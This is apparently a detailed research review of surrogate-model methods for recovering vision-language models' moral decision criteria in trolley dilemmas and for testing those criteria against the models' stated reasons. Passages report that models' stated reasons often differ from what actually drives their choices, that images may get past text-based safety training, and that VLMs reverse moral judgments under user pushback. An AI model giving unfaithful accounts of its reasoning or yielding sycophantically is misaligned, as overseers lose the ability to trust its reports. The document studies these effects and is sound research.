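Part of the gap arose because most of the models could tell true statements from false ones. Two models that are usually right will have correlated answers even if they weigh the evidence differently. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. On questions that both models answered correctly, the models instead agreed more on the effects of deletions than on confidence. Chlenski and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

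A trolley surrogate could have the same problem. If a VLM usually answers "yes" when acting saves ten people and "no" when it saves one, a forest that has learned only the ratio of lives will have high overall fidelity without revealing anything about how the VLM treats gender or status. Calculating fidelity separately for each ratio would expose this. A researcher could also take pairs of configurations that differ in one attribute and compare the change in the VLM's answers with the change the forest predicts. The Interaction subset has 1,024 such pairs for each two-valued attribute. However, if the researcher holds out 20% of configurations at random, only about 41 of these pairs will have both members in the test set, so holding out whole pairs is better.

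### Fidelity, length and the size of the claim

Higher fidelity usually requires a longer surrogate. In Liu and Yang's audit of 32 clinical models, the surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote had a median of 128 terms and a mean R² of 0.976. A simpler surrogate with 42 terms, fitted by an analyst, reached 0.959. With three times as many terms, the unexplained variance fell from 4.1% to 2.4%, a large relative reduction. But a doctor could not take in 128 terms at a glance, and even 42 would be a lot.

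Liu and Yang had required a mean R² of at least 0.95 before they ran the audit. The overall mean passed, but it concealed large differences between types of model:

| Type of model | Mean R² | Mean absolute difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.085 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.141 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.269 |

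The neural networks would have missed the threshold on their own. For a prediction near 50%, a difference of 0.269 in log-odds is about 7 percentage points. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the networks raised the mean R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. The small gain is mildly encouraging for research on closed VLMs, which depends on queries, though a VLM is far larger than these networks and takes much more complicated inputs.

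No fixed threshold guarantees that a surrogate has captured every important criterion. Suppose a VLM always refuses to act if acting would kill a child, but a child is at risk in only 5% of cases. A surrogate that misses this rule could still agree with the VLM in at least 95% of cases.

How much fidelity a surrogate needs therefore depends on the claim. A surrogate that achieves most of the possible improvement over a constant is probably enough to show that lives saved have a large effect. A claim about one feature or interaction needs a more direct test. The researcher can fit the surrogate with and without that feature or interaction and check whether including it improves the log loss on held-out configurations by more than chance would explain.

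### Equally faithful surrogates can disagree

High fidelity does not guarantee a unique explanation, because equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting accounts of which features drive the same system (*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, 2026). This is called the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best one found.

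Correlated features are a common reason a surrogate can match a VLM's answers without using the same criteria. Suppose a VLM answers "yes" exactly when the person at risk is wealthy, and in the test images 95% of wealthy people wear suits, compared with 5% of other people. A surrogate that uses only suits agrees with the VLM 95% of the time. With a little noise in the answers, it could be hard to distinguish from a surrogate that uses wealth.

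A balanced design removes this cause. If wealth and suits varied independently, the surrogate based on suits would agree with the VLM only half the time. The Interaction subset is balanced in this way, so two accurate surrogates should agree on large effects there, though they can still disagree about small ones, such as the doctor's effect in the earlier example.

The best response to the objection is to examine many surrogates instead of one. A researcher can train 50 forests on different resamples of the configurations, keep those whose log loss is within, say, 1% of the best, and report the range of each effect across them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a related method that combines a feature's estimated effects across many near-optimal models. If gender raises the probability of "yes" in some of the forests and lowers it in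 others, the data do not support a claim about the direction of its effect.

A single stability score can miss large differences in a feature's effect. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability by the average cosine similarity between explanations, treating each explanation as a vector of feature effects. Suppose lives saved has an effect of 0.25 in two forests, while the doctor has an effect of 0.10 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The cosine similarity is about 0.96, although the doctor's effect is five times larger in the first forest. The largest effect dominates the score, so it is better to report the range of each feature's effect across forests.

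*The Impact of Stochasticity* also cites evidence that different explanation methods often give substantially different results for the same model and input. Comparing SHAP values with the simple differences in the share of "yes" answers is a useful check, and the balanced design makes it easy.

### Rudin's objection

Some critics think surrogates are the wrong approach even when their fidelity is high. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong for some inputs. If it were always right, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and a user may not know when to trust it.

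Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate can match nearly all of a model's predictions while using different features. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so the linear model's race term could have picked up nonlinear effects of age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

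Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an approximation can still provide functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how a model's outputs change with its inputs. They cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at this. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues for improving explanations and testing them within stated limits rather than giving them up.

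The tabular study offers some practical support for this reply. Biloš and colleagues say that their rules are not claims about internal computation, but they used the rules to predict how each model would fail. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote among similar rows, so they predicted that changing the labels of the rows with the most attention would mislead it, and it did. However, Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. A surrogate therefore has to pass tests it could fail, because a sensible-looking explanation is not enough.

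The strength of the objection depends on what a researcher claims. A decision criterion, as defined here, is a pattern in the VLM's answers, which is close to what Rudin means by a summary of predictions. The COMPAS problem is also less serious in the Interaction subset, because a person's colour is unrelated to every other recorded attribute. Some of the problem remains, because a figure with darker skin also has darker pixels, and a VLM might respond to either.

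The argument about the wrong 10% matters most for individual decisions. A defendant needs the reason for their own score, so high average fidelity doesn't help them if the explanation of that score is wrong. But a researcher who wants to know whether a VLM gives more weight to high-status people can accept some wrong predictions, as long as the errors don't depend on status. Part of the 10% may also be noise that no description of the configurations could predict.

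Rudin advises using an interpretable model from the start, mainly for high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes these from low-stakes tasks, such as image classification on the internet. If a hospital used a VLM to decide which patients to treat first, a surrogate that agreed with it 90% of the time would not be an adequate safeguard.

### Fidelity outside the tested cases

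A fidelity score is an average over a particular set of test cases. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that their measures of faithfulness depend on the distribution of the test data. Agreement between a VLM and a tree also depends on it.

Suppose a forest agrees with a VLM in 70% of cases at a ratio of 1:1, 85% at 1:2, 95% at 1:5 and 98% at 1:10. With equal numbers of cases at each ratio, its overall agreement is 87%. If three quarters of the cases had a ratio of 1:1 and the rest were split evenly, it would be about 76%, although neither the forest nor the VLM had changed. Publishing the four figures separately would let readers work out the average for any mix of cases.

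Chlenski and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to explain GPT-4o. Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time in the third of questions where a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer most strongly, and 47% of the time in the rest. Chance would give 29%.

Fidelity is unknown for inputs unlike any in the test set, and trees extrapolate badly. Suppose a researcher uses the forest to predict a VLM's answer when acting kills two people to save one, a case the Interaction subset does not seem to cover. With one-hot coding, all four ratio columns are 0, which never occurred in training, so the prediction depends on whichever leaves the case happens to reach. With a single numerical column, each tree treats the case as if the ratio were 1:1, the lowest in training. The forest would then predict "yes" as often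 as when the numbers are equal, even though the VLM might firmly refuse to kill two people to save one.

Only new answers from the VLM can fill this gap. If agreement is around 85%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 new configurations. The existing test set, a fifth of the Interaction subset, has only about 100 configurations per ratio, so the margin for each ratio is about 7 points.

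## What did the surrogates show about moral choices?

When trolley cases came as images, the surrogates attributed a larger share of the VLMs' answers to who the people were and a smaller share to how many there were. Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures distract VLMs from moral reasoning and amplify demographic bias. The answers did change between modes, sometimes drastically, but it is much less clear that they became more biased. The surrogate results are shares of a total that may have shrunk, so a larger share for demographics may not mean a larger effect.

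### Less quantity, more character

Yang and colleagues report each surrogate's contributions as shares for quantity, character and action bias. The most striking shift was in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| | Caption mode | Image mode |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | about 22% | under 5% |
| Character | 58% | 95% |
| Action bias (the remainder) | about 20% | under 5% |

The paper describes a shift in the same direction for the other VLMs but gives no percentages. Quantity and action bias both had substantial shares in text mode, as they did in caption mode.

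They also compared three kinds of joint effect:

- **Equal numbers and a character attribute.** This effect was strongest in caption mode. Yang and colleagues suggest that VLMs fall back on demographic cues when the numbers give no guidance.
- **Two attributes of one person**, such as "female" and "doctor". This was strongest in image mode for almost all the models.
- **Attributes of two different people.** This was also strongest in image mode for almost all the models. In Qwen3-VL-32B it rose from about 0.20 in caption mode to about 0.40 in image mode.

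### What the answers show without a surrogate

The Quantity subset is a simpler test of the same models because only the ratio of lives matters. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10% of cases when acting would save one person and kill ten, and in about 60% when it would save ten and kill one. In image mode, it acted in 30–35% of cases at every ratio, including when acting would kill ten people to save one. Qwen3-VL-8B barely distinguished between saving one life and saving five in image mode, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B changed less between text and image.

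LLaVA-v1.6-34B went from acting in about 10% of cases in text mode to nearly 100% in image mode, whatever the ratio. Yang and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of visual distraction. But they also fitted a line to each VLM's rate of acting against the net number of lives saved, and LLaVA's slope was close to zero in all three modes. The image changed LLaVA's default answer, but it can't have removed much sensitivity to numbers, because LLaVA had hardly any in text mode.

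Gemini-2.5-flash was the exception. Its slope stayed high and stable in image mode.

The Single Feature subset shows how the structure of the act mattered. The coefficients below are changes in the log-odds of acting when the harm is a means to the goal instead of a side effect, or when the decision-maker gains from acting:

| | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
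| Harm as a means, GPT-4o-mini | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Personal gain, LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

For a VLM that would otherwise act half the time, −0.42 lowers the rate of acting to about 40%, and +0.06 raises it to about 51%. So LLaMA's aversion to using someone as a means was modest in text and absent in images. More than a third of that change appeared in caption mode, where the VLM did not have to decide from a picture. GPT-4o-mini had no clear aversion to begin with. The two Qwen models' preference for personal gain changed across modes much as LLaVA's did. Gemini behaved much the same in every mode and had a stronger preference for personal gain than the others.

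The same subset also measured preferences between groups. In text mode, the VLMs favoured humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals. They also tended to favour women over men, the poor over the rich and the unhealthy over the healthy. These preferences weakened in caption mode and fell almost to zero in image mode. The paper gives the preference for humans over animals in text mode as about 0.9 in one sentence and below 0.5 in another, where "text" is probably a mistake for "image".

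### How character can dominate and collapse at once

These last results seem to contradict the surrogate results. In one experiment, images nearly erase the VLMs' preferences between kinds of people, but in the other, the kinds of people involved account for 95% of what drives Qwen3-VL-8B's answers.

Both can be true, because the 95% is a share. The table gives invented absolute contributions, in arbitrary units, that reproduce the published shares. The two image columns describe different VLMs:

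| | Caption mode | Image mode, weaker effects | Image mode, stronger character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.22 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Character | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Action bias | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Character's share | 58% | 95% | 95% |

In the middle column, the effect of character falls by two thirds, from 0.58 to 0.19, but its share still rises to 95% because the other effects fall by a larger proportion. In the right-hand column, the effect of character grows. Only this second case would justify saying that images amplify demographic bias. The published percentages fit both columns equally well.

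The collapse in the Single Feature subset makes the middle column more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the two experiments use different cases. The strongest preferences in text mode concerned species, age and criminality, none of which vary in the Interaction subset. The Interaction subset also varies the colour, gender and status of the decision-maker, so "character" there includes whether the VLM is told it is a black female artist or a white male boss. It consists entirely of trolley problems, while the Single Feature subset covers 23 dilemmas.

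Comparing the shares of "yes" answers tests for bias directly, without a surrogate. For instance, one can compare cases where the person on the side track has high status with cases where that person has low status. With 1,024 configurations on each side, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 4 percentage points. If the differences are larger in image mode than in caption mode, bias has grown.

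### Noise also looks like character

An increase in random answers could also raise character's share, because a forest that spread its credit evenly would give character about 82% of the main effects, as the discussion of fidelity explained. Character's share of the joint effects could be even higher, since 225 of the 231 possible pairs of columns include at least one character column. If Yang and colleagues counted all those pairs as character, a forest that had learned only noise would give character between 82% and 97% of the total, leaving action bias aside. Qwen3-VL-8B's 95% is within that range.

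Noise probably did increase, since the VLMs answered less consistently in image mode, but without fidelity figures nobody can say by how much.

The joint effects raise the same doubt. When quantity loses influence, its interactions with character also shrink. If the published intensities are shares, the interactions among characters then make up more of the total, even if their absolute size stays the same. If the total halved, the share of an unchanged effect would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. Publishing the absolute values, alongside those from a forest trained on shuffled answers, would resolve this.

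### Saying "yes" and choosing to act

In every trolley case, answering "yes" means choosing to act. A VLM that tends to say "yes" to questions about images would therefore seem to have become willing to sacrifice people, and the tendency would appear in the surrogates as action bias.

Some VLMs do have a bias towards answering "yes". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and smaller relative of the LLaVA model in the moral study. On three sets of questions about images, it answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct only about half the time. They reduced the bias by shifting the model's attention (the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input) in the later layers away from the tokens that precede the image and towards the image and the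 question. *VaPR* (2025) also found a bias towards "yes" in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

With text alone, the bias can go the other way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that language models lean towards "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

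A VLM that leans towards "no" in text and "yes" with images would go from acting 10% of the time to nearly 100%, as LLaVA did, without any change in how it weighs lives. It would also appear to have no demographic preferences with images, since it would give the same answer whichever group stood to die.

Such a VLM could seem to have a moral outlook. Yang and colleagues report that in image mode LLaVA favoured care and loyalty more and largely abandoned authority and purity. In their published examples, "yes" means letting a starving stranger take food (care over authority), giving a larger bonus to a colleague in need (care over fairness), and calling the parents of a friend who is self-harming (care over loyalty). It also means swearing an oath at a national ceremony (loyalty over purity) and letting an elder eat with unwashed hands (authority over purity). A model that answered "yes" to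 all five would choose care whenever it was an option and never choose purity. Those answers would not explain why LLaVA came to favour loyalty more than authority, though the other dilemmas might.

Reversing the question would separate the two explanations. If a VLM answers "yes" to both "Will you press the button?" and "Will you leave the button alone?", it is biased toward the word "yes". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered language models' moral choices, and concluded that earlier findings about those choices could not be upheld.

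A bias towards "yes" can't explain LLaMA's flattened response to the ratio of lives, though, because LLaMA acted in only about a third of image cases.

### Distraction or neglect?

Yang and colleagues think the visible scene draws the VLM's attention away from the numbers. A rival explanation is that the VLM makes less use of anything presented as an image, including the numbers. It may misread them, or read them correctly but give them little weight.

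Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed the Interaction paragraphs almost perfectly, so misreading probably doesn't explain its results. But a VLM may still not use text that it can transcribe accurately. Across seven models, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between errors in transcribing an image and accuracy on the questions it contained.

They also found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% of school maths problems when both the problem and the instruction were in the image, but only 4% when the instruction came as text instead. The moral study's image mode also puts the case in the image and the instruction in text. The maths scores fell mostly because the model didn't write out its working, so a comparable drop in the trolley cases is unlikely, but the placement of the instruction could still explain part of the difference between modes.

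A VLM might also rely on the drawn figures instead of the paragraph. In *TokenSwap*, most of the loss in accuracy came from recognising what the pictures showed. The accuracy gap grew from 13.5 percentage points when one picture replaced a word to around 20 points when more pictures replaced words. A trolley image at a ratio of 1:10 contains many more figures than one at 1:1. If VLMs miscount crowds, they will make the most errors where the numbers should matter most, and their choices will change less as the ratio increases.

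To check that the Qwen models understood the dilemmas, Yang and colleagues plotted the models' internal states just before the final output. The states clustered by the moral concern that the answer favoured. This shows that the states are related to the answers, but not that the models understood the dilemmas, since the same would be true of a model that had misread the case. The clusters overlapped most in caption mode, even though caption-mode answers in the Quantity subset closely tracked text-mode answers.

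Two other studies provide evidence of neglect. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading justifications, such as a claim that a refugee separated from their children is a criminal, could change the moral judgments of 23 VLMs. The justifications reversed an average of 41–45% of judgments when they were in the prompt and 23–27% when they were printed on the image, depending on the moral domain. The two VLMs that were also in the moral dilemma study followed this pattern. The rates for LLaVA-v1.6-34B were 33–38% in the prompt and 10–17% on the image, and those for Qwen3-VL-8B were 38–42% and 24–30%.

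Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, paired each of 8,444 images with several written actions and asked people how acceptable each action was in that setting. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger may sound risky until the image shows an overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight. Six VLMs then rated the same actions. In cases where people had relied on the image, 54–79% of the models' step-by-step explanations based the rating on the text alone or on no clear evidence. The models often described the image, but removing it frequently left the rating unchanged.

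The two studies are compatible if VLMs generally underuse information in images, even though neglecting the image, as the VLMs in MM-SCALE did, seems like the opposite of visual distraction. In MM-SCALE, the text describes the action and the image supplies context, so a VLM that neglects the image relies mostly on the text. In the trolley cases, the image contains the entire dilemma, so a VLM that neglects it has little to base an answer on. Its answers would then depend less on the number of lives, on harm as a means and on demographic groups, which is broadly what the Quantity and Single Feature subsets show.

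Showing the VLM an image of the paragraph without the scene would help decide between the two accounts. Its choices should again depend on the ratio of lives if the scene was distracting it, but should stay flat as the ratio changes if it underuses text in images. Removing the scene would also eliminate any errors in counting the figures, so the test would need factual questions about each case to check for miscounting.

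### Pixels and fast thinking

Yang and colleagues attribute the stronger joint effects in image mode to "pixel-level feature correlations". In their view, VLMs react to isolated keywords in text but to a person's whole appearance in an image. The surrogates can't show this because they received only codes for colour, gender and status, and these codes are the same for the drawing and the printed words.

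Testing the claim requires changing the image while keeping the configuration the same. A researcher could redraw the doctor without a white coat, or pair a paragraph about a female doctor with a drawing of a man. The five existing renderings of each configuration are less useful for this because they mainly vary the background and layout.

For a broader interpretation, Yang and colleagues draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They suggest that images trigger something like System 1 in VLMs. This is an analogy, since they did not measure the speed or amount of reasoning. The final answer was a single word in every mode, so the VLM could not deliberate in writing at that point, even in text mode.

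The analogy also leads to a prediction that fails. Yang and colleagues summarise the version of the theory that psychologists apply to moral judgment, in which fast emotional reactions make people refuse to harm someone directly, while slow thinking lets them weigh harms and benefits. If images switched VLMs to fast thinking, the number of lives should matter less and the aversion to using someone as a means should grow. The number of lives did matter less in several models, but the aversion vanished in LLaMA, and GPT-4o-mini became slightly more willing to act when the harm was a means.

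A different study found the pattern that the theory predicts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, built dilemmas from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls an android. In one dilemma, the android can obtain information that may protect humans, but only by shooting another android. Nine of 12 models made significantly different choices in the plain text version and the full game version, and all nine became less willing to shoot. For seven of the models, Li and colleagues also added the game's dialogue and screenshots to the text separately. These are the shares of choices to shoot for four of them, rounded to whole percentages:

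| Model | Text only | With dialogue | With images | With both | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 64% | 40% | 18% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77% | 27% | 14% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38% | 7% | 26% | 4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% | 53% | 17% |

The models chose between named options, which Li and colleagues presented in every possible order, so a bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the screenshots add information that the text lacks. For Gemma, written dialogue also had a larger effect than images. Still, the result shows that pictures don't always make models more willing to cause harm. The trolley study also supports this, since images made LLaMA less willing to sacrifice one person for ten.

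### Safety training and refusals

Yang and colleagues offer another explanation that does not depend on psychology. Developers apply most safety training to text, so an image may bypass it. Their evidence is that Gemini refused less often in image mode. In the Single Feature subset, its refusal rate was 1.06% in text mode, 1.03% in caption mode and 0.51% in image mode, and the drop in the Interaction subset was proportionally larger. Gemini almost never refused factual questions about the Interaction images in any mode, so the refusals seem to be a response to the moral question.

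This is reasonable evidence that Gemini refuses less often when given images, but weak evidence about the other results, because refusals never made up much more than 1% of cases. Gemini was also the VLM whose decisions changed least between modes. If losing this safeguard had caused the larger changes in behaviour, Gemini should have changed most, since it is the model known to have lost it.

### Other prompts and newer models

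A surrogate describes how a VLM answers one form of question, but VLMs readily change moral judgments when the conversation changes. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked 13 VLMs whether the behaviour in a picture was morally wrong, then disputed the answer without offering new evidence. On two sets of images, open models reversed their judgments in 34% and 43% of cases on average, and proprietary models in 7% and 16%. GPT-4o-mini reversed only 3–4%, so its trolley criteria may be fairly robust to such pressure. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed 11% and 20%.

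Some of these reversals had little to do with morality. After the challenge, Qwen2-VL-2B called almost every picture morally wrong, including all 600 in one set. Rabby and colleagues attribute such cases partly to a breakdown in the model's output, which may also explain LLaVA's near-constant "yes".

Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better protected against visual distraction, because Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than Qwen3-VL-8B. But they compared only two models, and the larger one still showed a doubling of joint effects between characters. Liu and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size across their 23 VLMs. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8B model reversed 40% of its judgments on average, and the 30B model reversed 53%. They used manipulations other than a change of mode, but their result is a reason not to expect size alone to solve the problem.

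In MM-SCALE, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most recent models in these studies, did no better than the small open models at ranking actions that share an image. Across all six VLMs and three prompting methods, the models ordered 53% to 62% of pairs the same way as the human ratings, even though Park and colleagues used only pairs that people rated at least one point apart on a five-point scale. Guessing would give 50%, and a single human annotator agreed with the other two 72% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, which also counts against the idea that VLMs fail on images because they think too fast.

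GPT-5.2 would be a good candidate for repeating the trolley experiment. When Sun and colleagues put both questions and instructions into images, it scored 91% on a broad knowledge test and 97% on school maths, compared with 92% and 96% for ordinary text. If it still responded less to changes in the ratio of lives when the dilemmas were shown as images, difficulty with text in images would be a much less likely explanation. The instruction should also go inside the image, since GPT-5.2's maths score fell to 85% when the instructions were given separately as text.

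## Do the recovered criteria match the model's stated reasons and its reactions to changed inputs?

Yang and colleagues asked the VLMs only for "yes" or "no", so their study doesn't show what reasons the models would have given, or whether editing the feature a surrogate ranks first would have changed an answer. Freedman and Toni tested both in June 2026, but for language models that received only text, and with a logistic regression as the surrogate instead of a set of trees. Their study is evidence about the general approach, but nobody has yet repeated it with images.

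### How the study worked

The models chose between two options, each with four attributes graded low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involved a trade-off. The three main themes were drugs, public policy and software. In the drugs theme, the aim was to choose the option with the better five-year outcome for patients, and the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

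Each theme had 400 problems for training the surrogate and 100 for testing it. Each problem had four versions, which differed in the order of the attributes and options. The model answered each version three times, giving 4,800 training answers and 1,200 test answers per theme. Freedman and Toni tested four model families (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each in a "thinking" setting, with more reasoning before the answer, and a "non-thinking" setting. They fitted a separate surrogate for each theme, family and setting.

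The models had to answer in one line, such as "A. Safety.", which gives the chosen option and the stated reason.

### Finding the driver of one choice

The surrogate codes low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. For each attribute *f*, the difference *d*_f is option A's level minus option B's, so it runs from −2 to 2. If *p* is the probability of choosing A, the surrogate is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ β_f *d*_f,

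and the contribution of one attribute is

*C*_f = β_f *d*_f.

A positive contribution favours A and a negative one favours B. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the surrogate predicts. Here is an invented example with β₀ = 0:

| Attribute | Weight β | Option A | Option B | Difference *d* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | high | medium | +1 | +1.2 |
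| Safety | 0.9 | low | medium | −1 | −0.9 |
| Durability | 0.7 | high | low | +2 | +1.4 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | medium | high | −1 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, which corresponds to a 79% probability of choosing A. Durability contributes the most, even though efficacy has a larger weight, because the options differ by two levels on durability and only one on efficacy. Knowing a model's general weights is therefore not enough to tell what decided a particular case.

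Trees have no weights, but SHAP values can be used instead. In this regression, an attribute's SHAP value in log-odds is exactly β_f *d*_f if the attributes vary independently and each has an average difference of zero. For a random forest, the driver is the feature with the largest SHAP value in the direction of the answer.

### Choices were easier to predict than reasons

The surrogates predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and a rule that only counted how many attributes favoured each option predicted 63.4%. The models evidently gave some attributes more weight than others, and fairly consistently.

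The stated reason matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for non-thinking GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2% for thinking GPT-5-mini on policy. Three of the four model families had a higher match rate with thinking than without it in every theme. With thinking, Ministral had a lower rate in every theme, and its choices were also harder to predict.

A model that named one of the four attributes at random would match the driver 25% of the time. A fairer baseline is a model that picks at random among the attributes that favour its chosen option. At most three attributes do, so when the surrogate has predicted the choice correctly, such a model would match the driver at least a third of the time.

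Some of the mismatches, however, come from errors in the surrogate. In about a fifth of cases it predicts the wrong option, and the driver then favours the option the model rejected. If the models always named an attribute that favoured their choice, none of these cases could match. The match rate in the other 80.4% of cases would then be 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%.

Near-ties account for many of the other mismatches. In the example, durability contributes 1.4 and efficacy 1.2, so a model that named efficacy would count as wrong even though efficacy mattered almost as much. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time taking the driver from the option the model had chosen. The stated reason differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Near-ties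 are a poor explanation for the mismatches in the quarter with the largest gaps.

The models also did not name attributes at random. In two control versions of the drugs theme, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and it was the surrogate's driver in 1.1% to 1.6%.

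Asking in a different way made little difference. In a fresh conversation, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases. Across two versions of the same problem, the scores agreed on the top attribute 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the stated reasons. But the scores matched the driver no more often than the stated reasons did, so a model can give the same reason repeatedly and still be wrong.

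### Removing the driver or the stated reason

To find out whether the surrogate or the stated reason was wrong, Freedman and Toni edited the problems and asked the model again. The "drop" edit removed an attribute from the descriptions of both options, and the "equalise" edit set it to medium for both.

In the invented example, removing durability lowers the total from 1.3 to −0.1, so the surrogate predicts B. Removing efficacy lowers it only to 0.1, so the surrogate still predicts A. If the model had named efficacy as its reason, these two edits would help show which attribute its choice depended on more.

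Freedman and Toni ran this test for GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policy and Ministral-3-14B on software, all in the non-thinking setting. The driver and the stated reason differed in 314 cases. The table gives the share of these in which each edit changed the choice:

| Edit | Applied to the driver | Applied to the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 59.2% (186 cases) | 36.0% (113 cases) |
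| Equalise | 59.6% (187 cases) | 30.6% (96 cases) |

This is good evidence for the surrogate because the surrogate could have failed the test. Freedman and Toni had fitted it only to answers to unedited problems. If its ranking of attributes had been an artefact of the fitting, we would have no reason to expect the driver to matter more than the attribute the model named. The agreement between the two edits strengthens the evidence. Dropping an attribute changes the prompt's format, and a model might treat a missing grade as a bad one, but equalising keeps the format intact.

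The percentages themselves are harder to interpret, because the models often changed their choice even when the attributes' levels stayed the same. Across all models and themes, two answers to versions of the same problem agreed on the option only 73% of the time, so some of the changes in the table are noise. Freedman and Toni do not report how often the choice changed in these 314 cases with no edit or after an edit to a third attribute. Noise should affect both columns, so it does not easily explain a gap of 23 to 29 percentage points. But it could explain much of the 31% to 36% for the stated reasons, and without a baseline nobody can tell how much those reasons mattered.

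Editing the driver left the choice unchanged in about 40% of cases. The remaining attributes may have been enough to support the same choice, so these cases are not necessarily errors. The test covered only three of the 24 combinations of family, setting and theme.

A further experiment on hospital cybersecurity plans used six attributes and two of the models. Equalising one attribute changed the choice in 9% to 24% of cases, depending on the attribute and the model, and changed the stated reason in 17% to 43%. For Qwen3-14B, the choice changed most often when Freedman and Toni equalised service continuity, but the stated reason changed most often when they equalised threat reduction.

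### Does the driver depend on the surrogate?

If equally good surrogates often disagreed about the driver, a mismatch with the stated reason would mean little. Freedman and Toni compared three surrogates of increasing flexibility:

- **Linear.** This is the main surrogate, in which a difference of two levels counts exactly twice as much as a difference of one.
- **Separate steps.** One-level and two-level differences have their own coefficients, but the surrogate still adds up the attributes.
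- **Lookup table.** Every combination of the four differences has its own probability, so the table can represent any interaction. The method pulls each entry towards the second surrogate's prediction, most strongly where there are few answers.

All three surrogates predicted 80.4% to 80.6% of the model's choices. In 60.5% to 61.0% of cases, the model's stated reason matched the driver the surrogate identified. Pairs of surrogates agreed on the driver in 92.5% to 95.8% of cases. Switching surrogates therefore changes the driver in at most 7.5% of cases, while the stated reason differs from the driver in at least 39%.

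The lookup table can represent interactions between attributes but gained almost nothing from this, which suggests that the models came close to adding up the attributes. A tree would probably have gained little here too. However, the trade-off rule allows 464 combinations of differences, with only about ten training answers for each, so the table has to rely partly on the second surrogate and isn't a fully independent check. The trolley cases may also involve stronger interactions.

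### Can models report their own weights?

Some models can describe their criteria moderately well. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had random weights for five attributes, and the weights never appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned by fitting logistic regressions to its new choices, and separately asked the model to report them.

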